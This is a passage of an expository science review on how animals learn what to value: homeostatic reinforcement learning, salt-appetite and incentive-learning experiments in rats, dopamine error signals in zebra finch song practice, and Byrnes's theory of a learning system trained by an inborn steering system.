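It is less clear how an animal could learn to avoid lethal states, since it cannot try them out. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its setpoint and knew nothing about which actions were good. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the setpoint. Each step away from the setpoint was slightly punishing, so the agent tended to turn back long before it reached an extreme. But each action moved the agent only one unit, and it could always undo the move. An animal that meets a predator or eats a poisonous berry gets no such series of small punishments.

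### Estimating a meal by its taste

Digestion is slow, but dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that an animal uses the taste and smell of food to estimate how much it will change the animal's internal state, then computes its reward from that estimate. The ability to make this estimate may have evolved or been learned from earlier meals.

This assumption helps answer an old objection to Hull, that food often fails to reward an animal if it bypasses the mouth. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley to drink milk, but not to have it delivered to their stomachs. In a 1969 experiment, David McFarland taught thirsty birds to peck a green key for water and then switched the water to a yellow key. Birds that received this water in the mouth learned to peck the yellow key, but birds that received it directly in the stomach never did. Yet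 water satisfied the birds' thirst by either route, and how much they pecked before stopping depended only on the total amount of water they received. In the theory, taste determines the reward, and the water that enters the body determines the deficit.

The separation is probably not complete. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Grove and colleagues in which mice learned to prefer fluids according to how well they rehydrated the body. The later effects of a fluid can apparently correct the estimate based on taste. Without this correction, an animal may work for things that don't benefit it. For example, animals seek out saccharin even though it has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin attribute this to the sweet taste causing an overestimate of what the body will receive.

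### A cue for salt

Homeostatic reinforcement learning specifies the reward an animal receives when it eats or drinks, but not how the animal should treat a cue or action it learned about when its needs were different. The animal could store a separate value for every combination of place and bodily state, but there are far too many combinations to learn. It would also have no stored value for a new bodily state.

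Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational 'Wanting'*, trained 12 rats to associate levers with tastes. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall preceded a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever preceded nothing. The squirts came whatever the rats did. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

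After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the brain's signals for severe sodium shortage, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. The rats tasted the salt again only after this test, and they now reacted to it mostly with pleasure, licking their lips and paws. Several days after their sodium levels recovered, they had partly gone back to avoiding the lever.

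Simple temporal-difference learning cannot produce this result. The stored value of the salt lever was negative, and the rule changes a value only after a new prediction error, so the rats should have stayed away until they had tasted the salt and liked it. Multiplying stored values by the strength of the current need does not help either, because a negative value multiplied by a positive number stays negative. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin propose this kind of scaling for habits, which would explain why hunger can invigorate habits unrelated to food.

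In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) add the logarithm of a number, κ (kappa), to the learned value of a cue. When the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue's value doesn't change. In a new state of need, κ can be large enough to turn a negative value positive. But the rats did not become keener on all three levers, as they would have if the same κ applied to every cue, so they must have known which lever meant salt.

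Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats used a simple kind of model, in which the lever predicted the taste of salt as well as something bad. This model cannot explain the rats' behaviour if it takes the value of salt from memory, because every memory they had of the salt solution was unpleasant. The rats had to work out the value of saltiness afresh from the current state of their bodies. They may have been slightly short of sodium at some time and tasted a little salt in their food, in which case they might have generalised from that experience. Otherwise, the link between lacking sodium and valuing salt appears to be innate.

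### When rats have to taste first

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine obtained nearly the opposite result with actions that rats had learned for themselves. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Then they made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices, so that the rats could learn nothing new during the test. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, even though sugar water should now have been the better choice. Other rats had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training, in sessions without a lever or chain. Burton and Balleine report that only rats with this kind of experience favoured the action for sugar water. Dickinson and Balleine call the effect incentive learning.

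A hungry animal may not work harder for a food until it has eaten that food while hungry. *Animal emotion*, a review of how researchers define emotion, describes an early study in which Balleine taught rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a new food. Hunger did not make them press more unless they had already eaten that food while hungry.

Rats may not need to learn about every food and drink separately. When the sugar water was more dilute, thirst increased lever pressing immediately. Dickinson and Balleine suggest that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. Even the links between hunger and food and between thirst and water may be partly learned. According to Burton and Balleine, rat pups deprived of food looked for it only if they had eaten while hungry before, and the same was true of water and thirst. The newly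 hatched chicks described earlier also had to swallow things before hunger affected their pecking.

The table compares three ways of computing value with what the rats did.

| How the animal computes value | Salt lever, in a new need | Action for sugar water, in a new need |
|---|---|---|
| Stores a value for each cue or action | Keeps avoiding it | No change, even after tasting elsewhere |
| Predicts the outcome and remembers what it was worth | Keeps avoiding it | Changes after tasting |
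| Predicts the outcome and recalculates its worth from current need | Approaches at once | Changes at once |
| What the rats did | Approached at once | Changed only after tasting |

Stored values can't explain the results of either experiment. The rats that had tasted sugar water while thirsty had never pressed the lever in that state, so tasting could have affected their pressing only if they expected the lever to bring sugar water. Recalculated worth fits only the first experiment, and remembered worth fits only the second.

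### Why the two results differ

The difference is unlikely to be because one experiment used salt and the other sugar. Robinson and Berridge note that rats have also failed to pursue salt through learned actions when they first became short of sodium. In some experiments salt-deprived rats did press a lever more, but a 1983 study by Dickinson and Nicholas suggests that they weren't pressing it to get salt. One group of rats had earned salt water by pressing and received plain water for free, while another had earned plain water and received salt water for free. When the rats became short of sodium, both groups pressed about equally. Being in a place where salt had been available seems to have excited the rats in general, which made them press more regardless of what pressing had earned them.

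Dayan and Berridge attribute the difference to the kind of control involved. A Pavlovian prediction of salt can draw directly on the body's current state, whereas instrumental choice may rely on memories of how good an outcome was. This account describes the pattern well but does not explain why the brain system that chooses actions would lack access to such useful information.

A possible reason is the distance between the cue and the outcome. In the salt experiment, the squirt came the moment the lever withdrew. In the incentive learning experiments, a rat had to press a lever, walk to a food tray and push open a flap. In Balleine's first study, rats that had trained hungry and were now full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. The change in hunger immediately affected how often rats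 opened the flap, the last step before eating, but had little effect on lever pressing.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening from drinking too much wine. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon, because the thought of it still appealed to him from a distance. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

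One theory explains this by dividing the brain into a learning system and a mostly inborn steering system. The learning system predicts how well things are going overall, along with many narrower things, such as whether a salty taste is about to arrive. The steering system has fixed rules, including one that treats an imminent salty taste as good when the body lacks sodium. Narrow predictions fade quickly with delay and distraction. The overall prediction reaches much further ahead, but it reflects what was good in the past. The salt lever produced a narrow prediction, so the steering system could apply its rule. Pressing a lever for sugar water produced only the overall prediction, which the rats had learned while hungry.

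A model called "reward bases" also keeps several predictions, but each is a full set of long-run values. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, suppose that the brain learns separate values for food, water and other kinds of reward, and weights them by current need:

V(s) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(s)

Vᵢ(s) is the value of state s for one kind of reward, and the weight mᵢ is how much the animal currently wants that kind. The animal learns each Vᵢ by the usual temporal-difference rule, using a separate prediction error for each. Suppose a lever has a salt value of 1. If the weight on salt is −1, the lever is worth −1 and the rat avoids it. When the rat's body runs short of sodium and the weight rises to 1, the lever is worth 1, though the rat has learned nothing new. A lever for sugar has no salt value, so its worth stays the same. The brain can make this adjustment without elaborate planning.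 Millidge and colleagues count that in the model's favour, because even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to bodily needs.

The model predicts that different dopamine neurons should signal errors for different kinds of reward. To test this, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from a monkey that saw pictures that signalled various amounts of juice or banana. Thirteen neurons responded significantly differently to the two kinds of reward, more than in any of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data. Several fired less than usual when a picture signalled the larger portion of banana, one of the monkey's two favourite rewards. A neuron that signalled errors in overall value should have fired more. The separation was only partial, because every neuron's activity also rose with overall value.

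Both accounts explain the salt experiment through predictions about particular outcomes, weighted by need, but they differ over actions several steps before the outcome. In the reward bases model, temporal-difference learning carries each value back from the outcome to the steps that lead to it, just as it carried the value of a seed back to the bush. Pressing the lever for sugar water should therefore have gained a water value, and thirst should have increased pressing immediately, but it did not. Millidge and colleagues could reply that a rat learns little about water unless it is thirsty, but that would not easily explain how rats with no need for sodium learned so much about salt. The idea that narrow predictions fade with distance from the outcome fits the lever and flap results better, although it is less precise and lacks comparable evidence from single neurons.

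Dopamine's role in adjusting a reward's value to bodily needs is uncertain. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, modelled dopamine responses to salt as depending on both its taste and the body's need for sodium. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) also found that dopamine neurons responded to salt differently when animals lacked sodium, but blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change the animals' appetite for salt. A dopamine signal can evidently reflect a need without causing the animal to act on it, at least in that part of the brain.

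### Goals without a bodily deficit

Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield extended the idea of setpoints beyond the body in *Where does value come from?* (2019). They argue that people and other animals keep track of where they are and where they want to be on several dimensions, and that an outcome has value if it brings them closer to where they want to be. Money can then have value in the same way as food because, as Yoshida and colleagues summarise the view, people set financial goals that serve as setpoints. A hundred pounds would mean more to someone far short of next month's rent than to someone who has nearly saved it.

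The extension loses one of the original theory's advantages. Keramati and Gutkin avoided the circular claim that animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek. They started from bodily stability, which researchers can measure. A financial goal is much harder to measure independently of the choices it is supposed to explain. It is also not innate, so something else has to explain why a person adopts it.

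Yoshida and colleagues describe homeostatic reinforcement learning as a basis for understanding motivation, some psychiatric disorders and social behaviour, and for building robots and simulated agents that look after several needs at once. The evidence for social needs is growing. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that regulates many bodily needs. The study identified a circuit there that appears to regulate the need for company much as other circuits regulate hunger.

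Their claim that the theory agrees with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, is only partly right. In the example with a shortfall of 40, losing ten units gives a reward of −900 and gaining ten gives 700, so losses weigh more than gains. But people often gamble to avoid a certain loss, while the formula favors accepting it. Losing ten units for certain gives −900, while an even chance of losing twenty or nothing gives −1,000 on average. Keramati and Gutkin had already acknowledged that their model did not account for this difference between gains and losses.

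Curiosity is a more basic difficulty, because no known bodily variable returns to its setpoint when an animal learns something new. Keramati and Gutkin call such rewards, and some social ones, a key challenge for the theory. Yoshida and colleagues treat curiosity as a separate source of reward that can help an agent find what its body needs. This is a reasonable way to build an agent, but it means that falls in the total deficit are not the only primary reward. Proposing a setpoint for novelty would help only if researchers could measure it, because an unmeasured setpoint could be proposed to explain any motive. Parents that sacrifice themselves for their young also do not fit the theory, since their behaviour serves reproduction but undermines their own stability.

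Overeating is a problem even though food is the theory's best case. An animal at its setpoint should find further eating punishing, yet people and rats with easy access to rich food often eat well beyond their needs. Keramati and Gutkin deal with this by adding a bonus, T, for very palatable food:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

When D is the square of the shortfall, a bonus of T acts like raising the setpoint by T/(2K), where K is the number of units in a portion. If a portion contains ten units and the bonus is 200, the animal behaves as though its setpoint were ten units higher. In simulations, agents given ordinary food settled at the setpoint, while those given palatable food of the same nutritional content settled above it. The bonus reproduces overeating but doesn't explain why some foods carry it, and with the bonus added, the proof that collecting reward keeps the body stable no longer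 holds. The bonus also amounts to a second innate goal, a liking for certain tastes that remains after the body has had enough.

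## How can inborn drives teach things the genome cannot specify?

A taste for salt can be innate because salt is the same in every generation. Many other things that motivate animals differ from one life to the next. A young zebra finch spends weeks trying to reproduce the song of one adult, usually its father, and its genes cannot specify that song because the father learned it too. A scientist may feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, although human genes contain nothing about science or colleagues.

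Secondary reward explains some of these cases, such as the value of a coin. But a finch that practises alone gets no food for a good note, so the note cannot gain its value by predicting a meal. The bird must score its singing against a standard it acquired after hatching. Birdsong is the best-measured case of this kind because researchers can record both the singing and the dopamine that accompanies it.

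### What a young finch memorises

Only male zebra finches sing. A young male usually memorises an adult's song by 35 days of age, and at about the same time it starts making sounds like a baby's babbling. From about 40 days its song contains recognisable syllables, though they vary a lot between attempts. It sings thousands of times a day until the song settles at around 90 days.

The genome may help select which song a young songbird memorises. *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation*, a review of methods for measuring brain chemicals, describes an experiment in which juveniles copied the songs of adults they could interact with, but not songs played through a loudspeaker. When a live tutor sang, neurons in the midbrain released dopamine into HVC, a region that controls the timing of song. A recording did not have this effect, even if it was of the bird's own recent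 tutor. When the researchers used light to activate this pathway during playback, the juveniles learned the recorded song. An inborn reaction to a singing companion could therefore cause a bird to memorise a song without specifying any of its notes.

According to *Neural circuit for social authentication in song learning*, juvenile songbirds copy recordings poorly if they only overhear them, but learn better if they can trigger the playback themselves. The bird's attention or motivation may therefore matter as well as company.

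### Dopamine during solitary practice

In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in six young males as they practised singing. The birds stayed with their parents until they were about 47 days old and then lived alone. From day 61 to day 100, the researchers recorded their songs and the dopamine in Area X, the song region of the basal ganglia, which are structures deep in the brain that help animals learn and select actions. A virus made cells in Area X produce a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it, and an optical fibre picked up the glow. The researchers followed 25 syllables, describing each rendition by 124 acoustic measurements and calculating how far it was from the syllable's eventual adult form.

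Dopamine rose after renditions closer to the adult form than the bird's recent attempts, and fell after renditions further from it. This happened for nearly all the syllables, about a quarter of a second after the syllable began. According to *Author correction natural behaviour is learned through dopamine mediated reinforcement*, an error in converting the sound files had clipped the most extreme values, affecting 15.9% of the audio data. The researchers repeated every analysis with the original recordings and came to the same conclusions.

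The dopamine response depended on the bird's recent record as well as on the current rendition. If P is the quality of the current rendition and P̄ is a weighted average of the last several, the response resembled

δ = P − P̄

Let P, the quality of a song rendition, be minus its distance from the adult form. The error is P for the latest rendition minus the recent average of P. Suppose a young bird's recent renditions have averaged 10 units from the adult form, and its latest is 8 units away. The error is −8 − (−10) = 2. Some weeks later, the bird's average has improved to 4 units, and it sings a rendition at 6. This is closer to the adult form than the earlier rendition at 8, but the error is −6 − (−4) = −2 because it is worse than the bird's recent average. The calculation is the same as for a reward prediction error, with song quality in place of food.

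Qi (2024), in *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning*, explains that an absolute score would make less sense because dopamine would be almost absent when the bird had most to learn and abundant once its song was finished. In fact, dopamine neurons fire slowly in adult finches, whose songs are as close to the tutor's as they will ever be.

Kasdin and colleagues also tested whether dopamine predicted how the song would change. They took blocks of 150 renditions and found which change in a syllable's sound went with the largest increase in dopamine. Over the next 600 renditions, the song tended to change in that way. It had already been doing so beforehand, but significantly less. This weakens the case that dopamine merely registers improvements caused by something else.

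The evidence remains correlational, as Kasdin and colleagues acknowledge. They also judged quality mainly by similarity to the bird's own adult song, not the tutor's, so a signal that pushed the song consistently towards any end point would have produced the same result. But they found more dopamine after renditions containing a feature of the tutor's syllable that the juvenile was starting to adopt, which suggests that the bird's song is compared with the tutor's.

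In *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with another measure of song quality. Qi's thesis describes the method. Software compresses an image of each syllable into 32 numbers, and a neural network learns to estimate the bird's age from them. If the network estimates 75 days for a syllable sung by a 70-day-old bird, the syllable is more mature than expected for the bird's age. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) reports that dopamine rose whenever the birds practised, well or badly, but rose more when they sang better than was typical for their age.

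The thesis also describes experiments that interfered with learning. Normally, a syllable's estimated age increases by about one day per day. When Qi silenced Area X with a drug for a day, this progress almost stopped in seven syllables from five birds. The birds did not sing significantly less, and the drug did not noticeably change the sound of individual syllables. Blocking a main type of dopamine receptor in Area X also slowed learning without reducing the amount of singing. So the birds needed dopamine in Area X to benefit from practice, though apparently not to keep singing.

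Signals from HVC cause cells in Area X to release acetylcholine, another brain chemical, which triggers the release of dopamine from nearby nerve endings. Some of the dopamine in Area X therefore comes from the act of singing itself and does not require the distant dopamine neurons to fire more. Qi and colleagues found that juveniles needed both chemicals to learn, but only dopamine varied with how well they sang. Measurements of dopamine in Area X combine the effect of singing at all with the effect of singing well. Kasdin and colleagues separated the two by subtracting each syllable's average dopamine response for the day.

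Experiments on adult birds provide the most direct evidence that dopamine can change a song. When researchers activated dopamine-releasing nerve endings in Area X each time a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, the bird began to sing it higher. Nobody has yet done the equivalent experiment on individual syllables in juveniles. Kasdin and colleagues say this experiment is necessary to establish that dopamine guides normal song learning.

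### Turning a memory into a standard

A burst of dopamine after a note can improve the next attempt only if the brain keeps a trace of what the bird just sang. Qi's thesis describes a model of this process by Fee and Goldberg. Input from HVC signals to a neuron in Area X which moment of the song the bird has reached. Input from a region called LMAN signals a random variation in the song, such as a slightly higher pitch. When the two inputs arrive together, they leave a temporary tag on the connection from HVC. A rise in dopamine then strengthens the tagged connection, making the bird more likely to repeat that variation at that moment, while a drop in dopamine weakens the connection.

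The dopamine neurons must also receive information about whether the note was good. Some of this comes from a region that resembles the higher auditory cortex of mammals. Certain neurons there fire when researchers play noise over a syllable the bird is singing, but not during normal singing or when the noise is played while the bird is silent. When researchers activated these neurons' connections to the dopamine region each time an adult bird sang a syllable at a certain pitch, the bird learned to avoid that pitch.

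In *Correctness is its own reward*, Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) propose a way for such neurons to acquire their standard. In their computer model, a circuit receives the tutor's song along with a sequence of timing signals like those in HVC. It learns to use the timing signals to predict the song at each moment and cancel the predicted sound. A note that matches the tutor's then produces little activity, while a wrong note is not fully cancelled, and the size and pattern of the remaining activity show how wrong it is. The learned cancellation therefore both stores the song and detects mistakes, so the circuit doesn't need a separate recording to compare with each performance.

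Gong and colleagues compared four versions of the model with recordings from adult finches, some of which heard noise during half of their syllables and were later deafened. The version that learned by changing connections to and from inhibitory neurons matched the recordings best. Its error signal was also good enough to train a simple reinforcement learning agent to reproduce a tutor's song. The result shows that a circuit can develop a detailed standard from experience if it starts with a suitable learning rule, though it does not show that finches learn this way. In a finch, the genome would have to provide that rule and perhaps the reaction to a live tutor.

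Dopamine in Area X may signal more than errors in single syllables. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) analysed 7,029 renditions of the motif from five juvenile finches. The motif is the sequence of syllables that a finch repeats. Early in development, dopamine tended to peak near the end of the motif. As the song matured, the peak moved towards the beginning. Temporal-difference learning could produce this shift, as in the example of the seed and the bush.

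Xiao and Roberts used light to suppress dopamine in 17 adult birds for a tenth of a second at a fixed point during singing. The song deteriorated in seven of the ten birds whose suppression fell near the start or end of the motif, but in only one of the seven with suppression in the middle. The song often kept getting worse after the experiment ended, and some birds lost whole syllables. Increasing dopamine at the same points had no such effect in five other birds. If dopamine only corrected individual syllables, the start of the motif would not be so important, and it is unclear why the song would keep getting worse after normal signals return.

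### Why song needs its own signal

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses birdsong to argue that a brain needs more than one reward signal. He imagines designing a bird that must learn to sing and also decide when to practise and when to forage. Rewarding the bird more for better singing should improve its notes. But a poor singer, which needs practice most, would get little reward from practising and would do better to forage. Rewarding the bird more for worse singing would keep a poor singer practising, but would also encourage it to sing badly.

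| Reward rule | Effect on notes | Effect on a poor singer's practice |
|---|---|---|
| More for better song | Improves them | Too little |
| More for worse song | Worsens them | Plenty |
| More for faster improvement | Improves them | Too little if progress is slow |
| Separate signals for notes and practice | Improves them | Plenty |

Byrnes also considers rewarding the bird for thinking about becoming a good singer. He doubts that most birds can have such a thought, and even if they could, the genome would have no obvious way to identify it in the brain. His solution is to send separate signals to the circuit that controls the notes and the circuit that chooses activities.

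The argument doesn't rule out a single signal. A fixed bonus for singing, added to a reward for quality, could keep a beginner practising, but it would still make practice more attractive as the bird improved and needed it less. A bird that planned far enough ahead might also practise to improve its future song, but only if it understood what practice achieves.

Recordings support the idea that the song circuit has its own signal. Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, played a short, song-like sound over one syllable on some renditions, so that the bird heard itself make a mistake. They measured dopamine in Area X and in a neighbouring region with no connections to the song circuit. Dopamine in Area X fell after distorted syllables and rose after undistorted ones. The difference was clear in all 19 brain hemispheres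 recorded in Area X, but in only two of nine in the neighbouring region. The average standardised difference was 7.4 in Area X and 0.8 in the neighbouring region.

The separation was not complete, because a light that signalled water to thirsty birds increased dopamine in both regions. These responses were smaller when the male was singing, and smaller still when he sang to a female. The reduction may help prevent an unrelated reward from strengthening whatever note the bird is singing, although Roeser and colleagues interpret it as a change in the bird's priorities.

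The male's priorities also changed the dopamine signal for song. When he sang to a female, the response to mistakes fell from 7.4 to 3.4. Her calls produced a response of 4.5 in Area X when they came during his song, compared with 1.9 when he was silent. Knocks, distorted sounds and recordings of female calls did not reliably produce this response. The same circuit can therefore receive signals about the song's accuracy when the male sings alone and about the listener's reaction when he sings to a female.

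These results support the part of Byrnes's proposal about learning more strongly than the part about motivation. The song circuit receives signals that largely bypass a neighbouring region, and blocking dopamine in the circuit reduces learning without reducing practice. But no one has yet found the signal that makes a poor singer want to practise, and Qi's thesis lists the brain region that motivates singing as a question for future research.

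### A learning system and a steering system

Byrnes's theory, used earlier to explain the rats and the salt lever, extends this idea to the whole brain. In this theory, the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum form a learning system that models the world and plans actions. A steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, handles reflexes and drives and produces the signals that train the learning system. In the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone presents the theory and argues that evolution has given each species a different collection of these training signals, so similar learning systems can acquire different skills. For example, humans learn a great deal from faces and voices, while young squirrels pay attention to acorns.

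The steering system needs some information about the world before the learning system has learned anything. In mammals, the cortex handles much of vision, but a brainstem structure called the superior colliculus also receives visual input. It has fast, inborn responses to cues such as movement, faces and threats. It can therefore provide a basic signal that a face is present before a baby's cortex has learned what faces are.

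A learner can build more complicated concepts from simple cues of this kind. Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with a detector for one object making another move, but no specification of what a hand looks like. The model uses these events to label likely hands, then learns the direction of a person's gaze using the built-in assumption that people tend to look towards hands. An infant could then use gaze to find out what an adult is attending to.

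This still doesn't explain the scientist's embarrassment. Her learning system has a concept of a respected colleague, but her steering system has no way to identify which neurons represent it. Those neurons came to represent the concept during her life, and different neurons could represent it in another person. Yet according to the theory, the steering system has to produce the unpleasant signal.

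Byrnes's answer is a set of learned predictors that he calls thought assessors. Each one receives information from the learning system and is trained to predict one reaction that the steering system is about to produce, such as goosebumps, crying or running from a predator. Learning strengthens the connections that improve the prediction and weakens the rest. The steering system receives only these predictions of its own reactions, so it can respond to them by fixed rules without having to interpret any concepts.

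A simple learning rule of this sort, much like Rescorla and Wagner's, is

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(y − p)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if pattern i is active in the learning system and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the strength of that pattern's connection to the assessor. The prediction p is the sum of the strengths of the active patterns' connections. The outcome y is 1 if the inborn reaction occurs and 0 otherwise. The assessor learns from the difference between y and p. Unlike a reward signal, y does not mean that anything good has happened. An assessor for fear learns to predict fear accurately even though the animal would rather avoid it.

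Byrnes estimates that there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors. One would predict how rewarding a thought is overall, roughly as the critic does in standard reinforcement learning. If the estimate is even roughly right, an animal has far more than "a few" innate standards and reactions for learning to build on.

### From tickling to jokes

Laughter is one of the theory's best-developed examples. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal to companions that an apparent attack is only play. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe. Researchers have found circuits of this kind in experiments with tickled rats. The theory also explains the later steps, but these explanations are mostly hypothetical.

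A baby lies under a lamp while its father wiggles his fingers and tickles it. The touch is slightly threatening and everything else is familiar, so the steering system produces a laugh. In the learning system, one pattern is active for the fingers and another for the lamp. Both patterns' connections to the laughter assessor start at 0, so the assessor predicts 0 and misses the laugh entirely. With a learning rate (α) of 0.5, both connections rise to 0.5.

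The next evening the lamp is on but nobody tickles the baby. The assessor predicts 0.5, but the baby doesn't laugh, so the lamp's connection falls to 0.25. A second tickle raises the fingers' connection to 0.625 and the lamp's to 0.375, and another evening without tickling lowers the lamp's to about 0.19. If this alternation continues, the fingers' connection approaches 1 and the lamp's approaches 0, so the assessor learns which pattern predicts the inborn reaction.

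At this stage, the sight of wiggling fingers can produce a strong prediction of laughter before they touch the baby. The steering system may use this prediction as an input and start the laugh early. As the child grows, its learning system develops more abstract patterns, including social threat, confusion and discomfort. A friend's teasing may combine mild danger with safety much as a tickle does, so the assessor can learn to predict laughter there too. Eventually a joke can have this effect even when no one present is in danger. The laughter is also a training signal that helps the learning system group these situations as playful or friendly.

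A similar process might explain the scientist's embarrassment. An angry face or voice could trigger an inborn reaction in a young child, and an assessor could learn to predict that reaction from what tends to come before it. As the child came to understand other people better, losing someone's respect might come to predict the same reaction. The scientist would then feel embarrassed in front of her colleague even if he showed no sign of anger.

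The theory has to explain what stops predictions from confirming themselves. If a prediction of laughter always caused laughter, the outcome would always match the prediction, and the assessor's errors would never be corrected. A child might go on laughing at something that was no longer playful. The steering system therefore needs independent evidence, such as touch or its own visual input, that can overrule the prediction. Such evidence is easy to imagine for tickling, but harder for a joke or a colleague's opinion, where the inborn senses provide little relevant evidence. Marblestone acknowledges that Byrnes's proposals do not yet fully specify the algorithms or the biology.

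Birdsong also supports this part of the theory only indirectly. Marblestone suggests that the finch builds something like a thought assessor for how well its song matches the tutor's. In the theory's usual account, however, an assessor learns by predicting an inborn reaction. The circuit in Gong and colleagues' model learns by predicting a sound, and the inborn contribution would be the reaction that marks the tutor's song for storage. Finches are therefore good evidence that inborn machinery can build a standard from experience, but not that it always does so by the process in the laughter example.

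Fruit flies offer some evidence that brains use many teaching signals. Marblestone notes that a fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, its centre for learning associations. These signals could train a separate predictor in each compartment. But this arrangement does not show that the predictors learn to anticipate inborn reactions in the way Byrnes proposes, or that mammals have anything like a laughter assessor.

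### Evidence from cell types

If the steering system contains many specific rules, it might need many specific parts. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that develops Byrnes's theory, presents evidence for this from recent atlases of the mouse brain, which classify cells by the genes active in them. The atlases include thousands of cell types, with the greatest diversity in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus mostly contain repeated copies of the same types, with modest local differences. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially diverse, and Richard Masland once estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000 types of neuron.

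The preprint describes the relationship between the number of neurons, N, and the number of types, T, by a power law:

T = cNᵃ

The constant c sets the overall level, and the exponent a determines how quickly types increase with neurons. The preprint proposes that a is below 1 in the learning system, so types increase more slowly than neurons, and above 1 in the steering system, so they increase faster. As an illustration, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many types if a were 0.5, and about 158 times as many if a were 1.1.

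The proposed explanation is that a general learning method works with many copies of the same unit. Adding copies lets it store and process more information, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without inventing a new kind of artificial neuron. This would also explain how the human cortex could become twice the size of the chimpanzee's in about six million years. Inborn rules cannot share parts so easily. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order, timed with breathing so that food does not enter the airway.

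The cell counts fit the theory but are indirect evidence for it, because a diverse region need not produce reward signals. Swallowing is an innate response rather than a goal, and specialised circuits for such responses could explain much of the brainstem's diversity even if most of them play no part in training the cortex. The retina also has dozens of specialised cell types, but they process visual information rather than produce drives. The thalamus, which relays information to the cortex, is also among the diverse regions, but the preprint does not assign it to either system.

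The power law also has problems. A region cannot contain more types of neuron than neurons, so the number of types cannot grow faster than the number of neurons indefinitely. The number of types also depends on how different two cells must be before researchers classify them separately. The preprint's atlas comparison is between regions of the mouse brain, but part of its explanation concerns how brains change over evolutionary time. That part rests on other evidence, including findings that learning structures have kept similar numbers of cell types and that the midbrain has gained new ones.

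Stimulating parts of the steering system provides more direct evidence that they produce drives. Researchers have caused thirst, itching, nausea and the need for air in rodents by activating particular groups of cells. The preprint also cites reports of people who felt despair or shame when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. The reports of shame are especially relevant to the embarrassed scientist because they suggest that an old, deep brain region can contribute to a complicated social emotion. But these reports concern only a few patients, and stimulating one region can affect others connected to it.

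### How fixed is the steering system?

The steering system also changes with experience, so the evidence does not support a strict division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that doesn't. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* cites studies in which puberty, body fat and social dominance altered circuits in the hypothalamus. In one of these studies, experience changed an inborn social behaviour by strengthening connections there. Byrnes took a stricter view in *Reward Is Not Enough*, where he described the hypothalamus and brainstem as more or less "locked down", with no learning at all. He reasoned that parts trained on a reward they calculate themselves could simply raise that reward.

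According to the preprint, such changes resemble updating a program's variables rather than rewriting the program. An animal's history can strengthen aggression or hunger without teaching the steering system a new concept. This answers the objection if experience only adjusts existing drives. The answer would fail if a circuit in the hypothalamus learned to recognise an arbitrary new object without help from the learning system. Without a test of that kind, the theory's defenders could describe almost any change as an updated variable.

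The preprint distinguishes its division of the brain from Paul MacLean's "triune brain", which put a primitive reptilian brain beneath a newer mammalian one. The preprint divides the brain by how its parts compute, not by when they evolved. The ancestor of all vertebrates already had both systems, and even fruit flies have a learning system. The steering system also handles more than basic needs, since the theory places inborn drives for curiosity, compassion and company there.

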